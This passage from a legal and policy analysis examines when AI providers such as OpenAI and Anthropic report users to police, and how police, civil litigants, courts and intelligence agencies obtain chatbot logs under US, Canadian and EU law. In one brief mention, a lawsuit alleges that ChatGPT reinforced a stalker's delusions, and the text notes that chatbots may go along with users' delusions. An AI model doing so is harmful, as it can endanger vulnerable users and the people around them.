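| OpenAI on referrals, April 2026 | "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |
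| OpenAI on police requests, January 2026 | "danger of death or serious physical injury to a person" |
| Anthropic's privacy policy, September 2026 | "serious harm to any person or to property" |
| Anthropic's policy on government requests | Imminent physical harm or death that quick disclosure may help avert |

OpenAI's test for police requests roughly copies the statute. Its test for referrals is stricter because the danger must be both credible and imminent, and the statute has not required imminence since 2002. The referral test also leaves out danger to the user, which the statute would allow OpenAI to report.

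OpenAI's wording has become looser. In August 2025 it wrote about a "threat", and by 2026 about a "risk", which a reviewer can find even when nobody has made a threat. In 2025 OpenAI said only that it "may" refer such cases, but in April 2026 it wrote that it does notify the police. It also dropped the words "serious physical" in April, though it may just have been saying the same thing more briefly.

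The biggest change is in the explanation that follows the April test. OpenAI does not require the user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, because there may still be a "potential risk of imminent and credible violence" without them. This is reasonable, since few people planning a murder would write down when they intend to do it. But "potential risk" is hardly a limit, and an outsider could not use the phrase to tell which of two angry users OpenAI would report. A similar standard, the "potential" for violence, let the FBI's investigations spread in the 1960s, although OpenAI's reviewers must start from something the user did on its service.

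The public therefore knows the general test, and that reviewers can act even when a chat does not mention a target, a method or a date. It does not know the "structured criteria", how much weight each factor carries or how much of a conversation OpenAI sends to the police. OpenAI says it would now refer Van Rootselaar's account, which shows that it has lowered its threshold, but nobody else can tell by how much without seeing the chats.

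OpenAI has a fair reason for some of this secrecy, since a careful plotter who knew every warning sign would know what to leave out. That reason applies more to how the software detects danger than to how people decide what to do about it. OpenAI could publish invented conversations and explain which ones it would report without helping plotters much.

Anthropic's privacy policy is broader than OpenAI's. Constantin reported that it lets Anthropic share personal data with law enforcement if the company believes in good faith that doing so is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm, including harm to property. The emergency exception in federal law does not cover harm to property. If the Act covers chat logs, Anthropic could not rely on that exception to report the text of a plan to burn down an empty warehouse. Anthropic's policy on government requests is narrower and closer to OpenAI's,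 so a user who read only that policy might think Anthropic would go to the police in fewer cases than its privacy policy allows.

Google's long-standing general policy for its services is that it may give information to a government agency if it reasonably believes that doing so can prevent a death or serious physical harm. This is close to the version of the statute that Congress replaced in 2002, which also required the belief to be reasonable.

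### Threats against Anthropic itself

Some of Anthropic's reports concern threats to its own staff and offices, and they show how far practice can depart from the published test. According to Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which summarised police records reviewed by the *San Francisco Standard*, Anthropic made at least nine such reports to the San Francisco police in 2026. Five concerned messages to Claude or to customer support, and in each case the company gave the police identifying details, such as a name, telephone number or billing address, even when its own security staff doubted the threat.

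On 29 July a user told Claude they were taking 20 pounds of explosive to Anthropic's office that afternoon. Claude responded with a suicide helpline and an emergency number. Anthropic went to the police the next day, after the afternoon had passed without an attack. The analyst who spoke to them did not consider the threat credible.

In August another user wrote that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". He later told the *Standard* he had not been serious. The employee who made the report was not worried for his own safety but said the company takes threats seriously and wanted a record of the incident.

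Anthropic had better grounds for telling the police in June. A man in Oklahoma, angry about a refund and unable to reach a human agent, wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. An employee ran a background check, found a criminal history involving violence and thought the threat credible, although Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma. The man told the *Standard* that the company had done what it was supposed to do.

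Any employer would want the police to know about messages like these. But it is hard to see how a company can believe in good faith that there is an emergency when its own analyst does not find the threat credible. Anthropic may have relied on a different exception in section 2702, which lets a provider protect its own rights or property and does not require any danger to life. Users who had read about the emergency exception would probably not expect a disclosure on that ground.

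Anthropic refused to show the police the actual messages from the man with the rifle, citing its internal policy, according to The American Prospect. This protected the rest of his conversation, but it left the police with a name and the company's account of what he had written, so they could not judge for themselves whether he was joking. They would ordinarily need a warrant to read the messages.

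Anthropic told the *Wall Street Journal* in July that it follows worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process", according to the *Prospect*. The company's security staff had already been tracking several of the people it reported. Of the known practices of AI providers, this is the closest to an ordinary watch list, because it follows named people and not just dangerous messages. It seems intended to protect the company, and a person presumably has to do something worrying to be added. However, Anthropic's description does not include criteria for adding or removing people.

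Anthropic relies even more on its own judgment when it reports other kinds of misuse. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company described operations in seven areas, including cyberattacks, scams and influence campaigns, and wrote that it had shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". The NSA accepted names for its watch list on much the same assurance, that senior officials at other agencies thought them appropriate.

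### How many referrals providers make

OpenAI has published its count of violence referrals only for July to September 2026, when they averaged a little over two a day. Without an earlier figure, nobody outside the company can tell how much the looser criteria changed the number of referrals. The count also does not show how many referrals led the police to a real danger.

Anthropic's known referrals became public mainly through arrest reports and police records. The nine San Francisco reports are a minimum count for one city and one kind of threat, so they give almost no idea of the national total.

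Section 2702 requires the Attorney General to tell the judiciary committees of Congress each year how many accounts the Justice Department received messages from under the emergency exception. The report must also summarise the basis for disclosure in investigations that closed without criminal charges, which is useful because some of those cases will have been false alarms. But the rule covers only the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, so the total would not include a referral to a county sheriff like the one in Florida.

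### Laws that require a report

Federal law already requires American providers to report apparent child sexual abuse images that they learn of on their services to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but it does not require them to look for such images. Congress had a constitutional reason not to require searches, since a court might treat a company that searches on the government's orders as the government's agent and apply the Fourth Amendment to the search. A law requiring providers to report threats of violence would have to observe the same limit.

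Lawsuits may create a duty to protect potential victims before any legislature does. In 1976 California's supreme court held in *Tarasoff v. Regents* that a psychotherapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. People who sue an AI company in California can argue that it, too, knew about a danger to a particular person, although the company is not a psychotherapist.

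One plaintiff, suing as Jane Doe, alleges facts close to those. She says OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous but did not warn anyone named in his chat logs or cut off his access. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she says OpenAI had deactivated his account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that a human team reviewed it the next day. The logs allegedly included a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was targeting. If she can prove this, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it could not have known whom to warn.

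The European Union has gone further than the United States. Since February 2024, article 18 of its Digital Services Act has required companies that host users' information to inform the authorities promptly if they learn of anything suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. Lawyers can dispute whether a chatbot is a hosting service, and the duty applies only if the company suspects an actual offence. Still, a European provider debating whether to report an account like Van Rootselaar's would have to consider whether the law required it to.

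Canada was still debating the principle in the weeks after Tumbler Ridge. Its private-sector privacy law lets a company disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, but the company must then inform the person concerned in writing. American law does not require this notice. Solomon did not rule out legislation, according to Global News' *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI’s changes after Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

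CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, pointed out that restricting access to chatbots would not settle what a company must do when it detects alarming behaviour by a user of any age. It also described talks about letting Canadian experts assess flagged ChatGPT conversations and decide whether to tell the police. Outside experts might judge better than a company with a reputation to protect, but showing them a conversation would already disclose it. If the experts worked for the government, the government would see the conversation before anyone had decided whether it should.

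The politicians disagreed about how much to ask of the companies. A Conservative quoted by The Logic did not want Canadians to sacrifice civil liberties, particularly free speech, to be safe. In the same article, the public safety minister, Gary Anandasangaree, complained that technology companies were not doing enough about the information they held. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* quoted one expert, Polsky, on how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". Another expert, Zajko, thought Canada's privacy law was long overdue for an update but warned against acting too quickly.

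### Whether providers should report more people

The case for a lower threshold starts with how little a provider can find out about a user. A reviewer who sees a violent fantasy cannot check whether the user owns a gun or has attacked someone before, but the police often can. If they find nothing, the user may suffer only an awkward conversation with officers, while a decision not to report can lead to deaths. The arrest of the man who told ChatGPT he would kill his ex-girlfriend supports this argument. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), says the report plausibly prevented harm, though that is a guess about what the man would have done.

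A police visit can do great harm if the user is mentally ill and panics when armed officers arrive, or if the police prefer to make an arrest. The weak point in the argument for a lower reporting threshold is its assumption that this harm is small. McArthur reported in 2022 that the authorities in Lee County, for example, had used section 836.10, the statute in the Claude case, to arrest at least two dozen children since the start of 2020. One was a boy at the end of fifth grade, whose family was fighting the charges. Some of those children may have frightened people badly, but a company that lowers its threshold cannot choose which police force will receive the report.

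Because real attackers are so rare, a lower threshold for telling the police would mostly add reports about harmless people. In June 2025, Van Rootselaar's account, which now looks like an obvious one to report, was one of an unknown number that worried OpenAI's staff. A rule loose enough to cover it would also have covered some of the others.

Disclosure to the police may also discourage people from asking for help. Some evidence comes from therapy. After *Tarasoff*, many American states required therapists to warn potential victims. The economist Griffin Edwards compared states over time and estimated in 2014 that mandatory duties to warn had raised homicides by about 5 per cent. Patients may have stopped talking about violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided the patients most likely to have them.

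A single statistical study of state laws cannot rule out other causes, and reporting by chatbot providers could do either less harm than reporting by therapists or more. A therapist can treat a violent patient, so losing that patient's trust may lead to deaths. A chatbot probably does less good, and may do harm by going along with a user's delusions, in which case scaring people away from it would matter less. But while patients usually know roughly what a therapist must report, most chatbot users don't know what a provider would report, so one widely reported arrest could frighten off people whom no provider would have reported.

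For these reasons Geist argued for more transparency from OpenAI and against simply sending more chats to the police. Transparency alone would not have saved anyone in Tumbler Ridge, but it would make the argument about thresholds much easier to settle. The review of old cases that Solomon announced would be a good place to begin. If OpenAI applied its current criteria to everyone it flagged in 2025 and published how many more people it would have reported, Canadians could see how many other users the police would have been sent to along with Van Rootselaar.

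## When police and courts demand chat logs

Unless someone's life is in danger, an agency that wants a user's conversations has to demand them through legal process. The agency must meet a published standard, and to get the text of a conversation, it must first convince a judge that it has done so. The FBI did not have to meet a published standard or get a judge's approval when it gave NSA a protester's name. Still, no judge has to approve the steps that come before a warrant, and the judge who signs the warrant normally hears only the government's side.

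### A demand from start to finish

Suppose a detective in Ohio suspects a man of poisoning his business partner in March and learns that the man uses ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) sets out what she must send the company to request his data.

An investigator can start with a preservation request, which requires neither a judge's approval nor any evidence. The Stored Communications Act then requires the provider to keep a copy of the records it holds while the agency obtains legal process. OpenAI keeps the copy for up to 90 days, and for another 90 if the investigator asks for an extension. If the user deletes the chats after the request, they remain in the copy. OpenAI says only that it may tell the user about the request "when circumstances warrant", so the user may well not know about it.

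The copy stays with OpenAI until the detective returns with a warrant. Some judges have found nothing unlawful in the practice. One held that a preservation request was not an unlawful seizure of a man's email accounts. The law professor Orin Kerr objected on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that the judge had relied on a precedent about whether the Act turned everything a provider did into government action, which was a different question. The argument that preservation is a seizure is stronger when the police have asked for a copy of a particular account. According to Anthropic's *Government Requests Report*, the company received preservation requests for 29 accounts in the second half of 2025, and demands for the content of only eight. Agencies may have requested the content of some of the others later.

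The detective can get the man's account data, such as his payment details, with a subpoena from a prosecutor. Some federal agencies can issue their own subpoenas. EFF, a digital rights group, has collected subpoenas that the Department of Homeland Security issued itself, including 21 to the social media site Reddit in the second half of 2025. ICE, the department's immigration agency, withdrew some subpoenas after users or companies challenged them. OpenAI also accepts subpoenas for account data.

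This step most resembles the watch list, because an agency can pick a person for reasons nobody outside it has approved. But it yields much less information, because account data does not include what the person wrote.

She needs a warrant to read the conversations. OpenAI requires any demand to describe the records sought, give the period it covers and "unambiguously identify" the account. General Yarborough's 1967 cable to NSA had no such limits. OpenAI hands over only what the demand specifies, so a warrant limited to March should leave out what the man wrote about his divorce the year before.

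OpenAI's staff then check the warrant. Anthropic also reviews each request and may reject one that is too broad or vague. A provider can ask a court to narrow or cancel a warrant, but it can't ignore one. Vercel, a web-hosting company, faced contempt proceedings when it failed to comply with a federal warrant. According to the Department of Justice's *Contempt Proceedings for Failure to Comply with a Search Warrant Conclude* (2026), the company admitted wrongdoing in June and agreed to pay the government's costs.

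OpenAI normally tells users before it discloses anything. The Act does not require the police to tell a user that they have a warrant for his messages, so he depends on the company's promise. A user who knows about a warrant can challenge it. In June 2026, lawyers for a Mr Kim, charged with securities fraud in Manhattan, asked a court to cancel a demand for his ChatGPT records. They argued that it was too broad, had the wrong dates and would expose their advice to him. Inner City Press (2026), a news site that follows the New York courts, reported that the judge told OpenAI the same day not to respond until she had decided.

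According to *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026), the judge refused Kim's request to cancel the warrant but left him free to claim later that particular items were privileged. Even so, Kim's lawyer got to argue before the government read the chats, an opportunity no one on the watch list had.

A gag order can deny the user the chance to object. The Act lets a judge forbid a provider to tell the user about a demand if, for example, the user might destroy evidence or threaten a witness. OpenAI promises to tell the user once the order expires. Until then only the company can object, even though the conversations are the user's. Riana Pfefferkorn, who writes about surveillance law at Stanford, asked in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (2025) whether OpenAI had ever fought to lift a gag order.

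The rules also depend on who the user is and where they live. If an agency wants a business customer's data, Anthropic generally tells it to ask the business first. For users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, OpenAI's Irish company requires an order authorised by a judge even for account data. Authorities outside Ireland must generally go through diplomatic channels or a treaty. OpenAI's American company may answer a foreign demand directly if it would be valid at home and is consistent with American law and international human rights norms.

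### Whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots

The Act's warrant rule, in section 2703, covers two kinds of company that Congress defined in 1986. An electronic communication service lets people send and receive messages. A remote computing service stores or processes data for the public. An email company easily fits the first definition. A chatbot company fits it less clearly, because users write to the company's own computer and usually nobody reads the message.

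In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) thinks it makes no difference that a chatbot user is writing to a machine. She takes up an argument by the surveillance experts Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell that the contents of a communication need no second person to receive them. She adds that courts have treated visits to websites as electronic communications for more than twenty years, although the browser communicates with a server. Courts have also counted search queries as content. This is a strong argument, since a question typed into ChatGPT closely resembles one typed into Google.

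The government seems to agree, at least in practice. A Homeland Security agent cited section 2703 when he applied for a warrant to serve on OpenAI in 2025. Pfefferkorn treats this as a concession that the Act applies, though she admits that he may just have copied the wording from his usual template for email warrants. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

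Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* summarises a panel at a 2026 privacy conference where lawyers thought the Act probably covers many chatbots. They acknowledged that a judge might decide otherwise because its definitions are technical and outdated.

In that case the statutory warrant rule would not apply, and only the Constitution and the provider's own policy would limit disclosure. OpenAI asks American police for a warrant or its equivalent before it discloses content. xAI's policy is looser, requiring "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", which Pfefferkorn calls ambiguous. A prosecutor could read it as allowing a subpoena for a user's conversations.

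OpenAI has relied on the Act in the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, arguing that the killer's ChatGPT logs should remain sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected the request on 3 December 2026 and set the logs' release for 8 December, with redactions for matters such as weapons advice, according to *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026). The dispute was about secrecy in court records, so OpenAI's defeat does not necessarily mean that police could get chats without a warrant.

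The Act may protect users better from private litigants than from the police. It bans disclosing messages "to any person or entity", as quoted in Combs Waterkotte's *Chapter 121*. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* argues that a civil subpoena to a provider for a subscriber's chats is therefore probably not enforceable. A litigant can still demand the chats from the user. The publishers who obtained 20 million logs were suing OpenAI itself and received them without identifying details, so their success would not necessarily help a husband seeking his wife's chats in a divorce.

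OpenAI (2026) published separate instructions for civil requests in April, and promises to notify users where that is lawful and appropriate.

### From bank records to Chatrie

If obtaining a chat log from a company is not a search under the Fourth Amendment, the Constitution does not require a warrant for it. The government's best argument that it is not a search has been the third-party doctrine, the rule that people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else.

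In 1976 the Supreme Court applied this rule to a bank customer's records. It reasoned that a person who reveals his affairs to another takes the risk that the other will tell the government. The decision left a very large category of Americans' records outside the Fourth Amendment. It came in April, the same month the Church Committee issued its final reports, which recommended tighter limits on watching Americans.

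Email was an early problem for the doctrine because everyone's email passes through a company. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that people can reasonably expect privacy in stored email and that the government needs a warrant to read it. Suarez and Mieczkowski regard *Warshak* as the closest authority for chat logs because users also write prompts and entrust them to a provider.

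The Supreme Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). It held that police had conducted a search when they obtained 127 days of records showing which mobile phone masts a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court reasoned that a phone is almost indispensable and sends these records just by operating, so its owner has not really chosen to share them. The records also reveal a person's family, politics and religion. But the Court called its decision narrow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), federal courts had apparently not decided by May 2026 whether chat histories fall under *Carpenter* or the bank case.

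The Court extended *Carpenter* on 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a Virginia credit union was robbed in 2019, police obtained a geofence warrant, which directs a company to identify phones that were in a given area at a given time. Google searched for phones within 150 metres of the building. Over several rounds, it gave police more information about fewer people, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) gives a detailed account of the ruling.

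The government argued that the police had obtained only about two hours of Chatrie's movements, and that he had switched on Google's location history himself. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected both points. She reasoned that two hours can reveal something very private, and that Google's prompts had not properly explained how much the company would record. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted her as saying that people do not hand their information to the government "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do".

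Six justices agreed that there had been a search. Four joined Kagan's reasoning, while Neil Gorsuch reached the same result by treating the records as Chatrie's own papers. In dissent, Samuel Alito considered the information voluntarily shared.

*Chatrie* concerns location history, but some of its reasoning fits chat logs even better. Kagan compared location history to emails, documents and other material that "a user reasonably views as his own", even when it is stored on Google's servers. The comparison to documents seems stronger for a page of worries typed to Claude than for a list of map coordinates.

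The government can respond that an email company carries a letter to somebody else, while an AI provider is in a sense the recipient, like the bank in 1976. The provider may also train its models on what it receives. Investigators could use that training to argue that users have no privacy, as former federal prosecutor Damien Diggs has pointed out, according to Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025). The *Warshak* court suggested that subscribers might lose their expectation of privacy if a provider announced that it would audit, inspect and monitor their email, and AI providers announce that they monitor chats for safety.

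This would be perverse, because scanning meant to find a few dangerous people would weaken everyone else's protection from the police. *Chatrie* makes that outcome less likely, since the majority refused to treat accepting an app's terms as giving up constitutional rights. The conference panel thought a chatbot's design could still matter, for instance if the chatbot passed conversations to plug-ins from several other companies.

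Even a user who wins this argument may have his chats used against him. Courts generally admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a warrant, even if the warrant turns out to be invalid. Alito predicted that, for this reason, the ruling would not help Chatrie. The Stored Communications Act does not keep the chats out either, because it has no rule of its own for excluding evidence.

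### Asking who typed something

In all the demands described so far, the police already have a suspect or an account. They can also start with the text of a prompt and ask the provider who typed it.

Federal agents did this in 2025. An undercover Homeland Security agent had been chatting with the administrator of several child abuse sites on the dark web, a part of the internet designed to hide its users. Agents had not been able to identify the administrator, but he had told the undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and had shared some prompts and replies unrelated to the crime. One prompt was "what would happen if sherlock holmes met q from star trek?"

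In September prosecutors obtained a warrant that described an OpenAI user by a prompt he had entered around 18 April and the replies he had received. They wanted his name, internet addresses and other identifying information for that month. *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025) revealed the warrant after a court in Maine unsealed it. OpenAI apparently complied by providing a spreadsheet, and the government has since arrested a suspect.

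Pfefferkorn judged this warrant acceptable, despite her worries about the method. The agents had evidence against one particular person and were missing only his name. They also used a specific prompt and two long replies, so OpenAI was very unlikely to find the wrong user.

A demand for the names of everyone who asked ChatGPT about a certain address would be different. It might identify an arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza, as Pfefferkorn noted of similar Google searches. The Fourth Amendment forbids warrants that let officers rummage in this way, which judges call "general" warrants. Courts have disagreed about how broadly the rule applies.

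| Case | Whom the police asked a company to find | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Seymour*, Colorado, 2023 | People who had searched for the address of a house before a fatal arson | Colorado's constitution protects search history, and such warrants need special precision. The court still admitted the evidence because police had acted in good faith. |
| *United States v. Smith*, federal appeals court, 2024 | People whose phones were near a robbery | The geofence warrant was an unconstitutional general warrant. The court again admitted the evidence on grounds of good faith. |
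| *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, Pennsylvania, 2025 | People who had searched for a victim's name or address in the week before a sexual assault | The conviction stood, without a majority on whether searches are private. |
| *Chatrie*, US Supreme Court, 2026 | People whose phones were near a robbery | Obtaining the data was a search. A lower court must decide whether the warrant was valid. |

In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. John Edward Kurtz* (2025), only three of the seven justices on the state's supreme court found no expectation of privacy in ordinary Google searches, as Kerr (2025) pointed out in *Are There Fourth Amendment Rights in Google Search Terms?* Bloomberg Law's *Pennsylvania Allows Warrantless Use of Google Searches on Person* (2025) reported this as the court's finding. In a concurrence, Mundy (2025) upheld the warrant because the police had probable cause. Donohue (2025) dissented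 and thought that people do have a reasonable expectation of privacy in what they search for.

The Sherlock Holmes warrant would probably survive under any of these rulings. A broad demand would be vulnerable to challenge in the states covered by *Smith* and would need careful drafting in Colorado, while the question is open in Pennsylvania. The *Seymour* court insisted on precision partly because of the right to free expression, which Suarez and Mieczkowski consider even more relevant to chatbots. People write whole paragraphs to chatbots and explain their reasons, so a demand for everyone who expressed a certain idea could easily include political opinions.

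Google has already fought a demand for politically sensitive search records. While looking for whoever planted pipe bombs in Washington in January 2021, the Justice Department sought the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the Democratic and Republican headquarters. Bloomberg Government's *Google’s Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026) reported that Google had cooperated with earlier warrants but called this one, from 2023, "grossly overbroad" and objected that complying would expose innocent people to scrutiny over politically oriented searches. The investigators had good reason to look, but the fight remained secret until June 2026, and the people who had made the searches presumably had no say in it.

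A judge has to approve a demand of this kind, but may approve a search for certain words without any evidence about most of the people who typed them. If the government asked who had discussed an upcoming protest with ChatGPT, the provider would be searching for activists by subject, much as the NSA did when it put a group or a topic on its lists. No such demand to an AI provider is publicly known.

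OpenAI requires that a request unambiguously identify the account, which should block most requests to find users from what they typed. It is unclear how the company would apply this rule to a warrant that matches several accounts. Arguing that such a search is impossible wouldn't help OpenAI much. Its witness in the Times case swore to something similar in May 2025, but a few months later the company apparently found a user from a question about Sherlock Holmes. The two facts may be consistent, because knowing the date of the question would have narrowed the search considerably.

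After geofence warrants grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States, the company moved location history onto users' phones, so it could no longer search everyone's records at once. Pfefferkorn urged AI providers to learn from this, although a similar change would be harder for a company whose users expect to see the same conversation on a phone and a laptop.

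### Chats as evidence and the question of privilege

A user can also object to a demand by claiming that the chats are privileged. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. A related rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Because people now ask chatbots for legal help, courts have been asked whether these protections cover chats.

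The best-known case is *United States v. Heppner*. Bradley Heppner, a former executive, used Claude to think through his situation after learning that he was the target of a fraud investigation. The FBI found 31 documents recording these conversations when it searched his home in November 2025, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes articles by lawyers. Heppner argued that the documents were privileged because he had used information from his lawyers and later gave them the results.

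Judge Jed Rakoff ruled against Heppner in February 2026. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner had consulted it without instructions from his lawyers. NAAG (2026), the national association of state attorneys general, noted that the lack of instructions also kept him outside an exception for experts who help a lawyer give advice. Rakoff also found that the chats were not confidential. Bienert Katzman Littrell Williams' *AI and Privilege* explains that he emphasised that Claude's users consent to a privacy policy letting Anthropic collect what they type and what Claude produces.

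A federal court in Michigan took a different view in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment case. Sohyon Warner, who had no lawyer, used ChatGPT to help draft filings, and her opponents demanded the logs. The court held that the logs were protected work product and that typing something into ChatGPT did not waive the protection, because it did not amount to telling an adversary. According to Crowell & Moring's *Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026), the court called ChatGPT "a tool, not a person", even if it might have administrators in the background.

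The outcomes of the two cases are easier to reconcile than the courts' views of chatbots. Warner was representing herself, so her drafts resembled a lawyer's, while Heppner had lawyers but worked without them. But Rakoff thought the provider's access to a chat destroyed its confidentiality, and the Michigan court thought that access hardly mattered.

A New York state judge also sided with a user in June 2026. The plaintiffs in a business dispute had subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts, uploads and replies that their opponent, John Recchio, had used to prepare court papers. The judge treated the records as work product and blocked the subpoena, and the plaintiffs said they would appeal, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*.

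Privilege and the Fourth Amendment are separate protections. Police need a warrant to read a man's emails to his brother, even though the emails are not privileged. *Heppner* therefore does not mean that police can take chats without a warrant. But under *Heppner*, once the government has the log, someone who confided in a chatbot as he would in a lawyer cannot claim attorney-client privilege. Someone who used it as a therapist generally has no privilege either.

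### How often it happens

The number of demands is small but growing fast. The table gives figures from OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports. "Met" means that the company disclosed some data.

| Provider and period | Account-data requests | Met | Content requests | Met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to December 2024 | 57 | 43 (75%) | 13 | 10 (77%) |
| OpenAI, July to December 2025 | 224 | 146 (65%) | 75 | 62 (83%) |
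| OpenAI, January to June 2026 | 620 | Not in the headline figures | 146 | Not in the headline figures |
| Anthropic, January to June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July to December 2025 | 20 | 7 (35%) | 2 | 2 (100%) |

Ordinary and emergency requests to OpenAI both rose about elevenfold between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. They were still rare compared with requests to other services. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, received 5,347 subpoenas from American authorities in the second half of 2025. That was about 17 times the 309 ordinary and emergency requests that OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists for the same months.

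OpenAI disclosed account data for 307 accounts in that half-year and content for 84. Anthropic's two content requests covered eight accounts. A single demand can cover many more accounts. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recorded one warrant in July 2026 for 232 accounts at an unnamed provider (*Search and Seizure Warrant Returned Executed*, 2026). The entry does not show whether the provider was an AI company.

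The percentages do not reliably measure how hard a company resists. Anthropic gave no data in 13 of its 20 account-data cases, but some of those requests may have been faulty or about people with no account. OpenAI met a higher share of requests for content than for account data, possibly because warrants, which a judge has already examined, contain fewer mistakes than subpoenas.

The figures also exclude every chat that police obtain without asking a provider. The *Washington Post*'s count of 12 court cases includes some of these, but it is probably too low. Waldvogel and De Vynck, in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, warned that police and litigants do not have to present everything they collect. According to TechSpot, police in many cases did not need to ask an AI company. The Congressional Research Service describes a vandalism case in which the suspect gave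 police his passcode and agreed to a search of his phone. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windscreens.

The man accused of starting the Palisades Fire in California tried to exclude material from his phone, including ChatGPT images of a burning city. A judge refused in April, according to *Palisades Fire Suspect Can't Toss Warrants, ChatGPT Images* (Clough, 2026). Police generally need a warrant to search a phone without consent, so a judge is often involved here too. But when police search the phone, the provider does not check the demand and can't warn the user, and its published policy makes no difference.

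Civil litigants usually get chat logs from the opposing party. In one case the *Post* described, a teenager sued four social media companies over harm to his mental health. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, in which he had asked what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. The teenager's lawyers said the chats did not affect the outcome of the case.

OpenAI may now contact the police about its users on its own judgment more often than the police bring it a warrant for what a user wrote. It received 146 requests for content in the first half of 2026, or about 73 a quarter, and then made more than 200 referrals to the police between July and September. Even if content requests doubled again in the second half of the year, they would average only about 146 a quarter. The counts are not strictly comparable, since one request can cover several accounts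 and a referral need not include a whole conversation.

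## What intelligence agencies can obtain, and what the public can learn of it

OpenAI's exact counts of subpoenas and warrants exclude any secret requests from American intelligence agencies. An agency can get a foreign user's messages from a provider without a judge approving that user as a target, and can later search those messages for an American's name. This route is the most similar to the watch list and the hardest to study, because no intelligence agency appears to have acknowledged collecting anyone's chatbot conversations.

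### How Section 702 works

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) regulates spying inside the United States for foreign intelligence. Under its ordinary procedure, the government must first show a special court probable cause that its target is a foreign power or acts for one. The court has eleven federal judges and usually hears only the government's side. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the intelligence agencies. Its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that the government had 606 targets in 2025 under this procedure and similar ones, including 49 Americans.

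Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, removes the need for individual court orders when the targets are foreigners abroad. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) and the ODNI report describe the steps:

1. Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the court a certification. It describes the information they want and sets rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching the results.
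2. The court checks the certification against the statute and the Fourth Amendment. Its approval lasts for up to a year.
3. NSA or the FBI chooses the targets. Officials must explain in writing why they believe each one is a foreigner abroad who is likely to have, receive or send foreign intelligence.
4. The government sends a directive to an American provider, which must hand over the messages of the accounts those targets use.

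The court sometimes rejects certifications. In February 2025 it rejected a new one on drug trafficking because the rules protecting Americans' information were not strict enough, and it approved a revised version in April. But it approves subjects and procedures, not individual targets. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, a fifth more than the year before. A target need not have done anything wrong, so a scientist or a minister's adviser could qualify because of what they know.

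### Searching for an American's name

If the NSA targets a professor in Cairo who emails a colleague in Ohio, it will also collect the colleague's replies. Officials call this incidental collection. Analysts can later search for the colleague's name without a warrant.

The search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. An FBI agent must also justify the search in writing and get a supervisor or lawyer to approve it. The Justice Department must audit the FBI's searches for Americans within 180 days. Congress wrote these requirements into law in 2024, after the FBI misused such searches.

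The FBI ran 7,413 searches for Americans in 2025, up from 5,518 in 2024 but far below the 119,383 of 2022, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community. NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together used another 7,724 search terms. These figures count searches and search terms, not people, since an agent may search for one person's name, telephone number and two email addresses.

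These searches closely resemble the watch list, since in both an official starts with a name and looks for it in messages that the government collected for another purpose. The official must now meet a written standard and searches only the communications of chosen targets, whereas NSA used to collect everything on an international link. But the person who approves an FBI search still works for the FBI.

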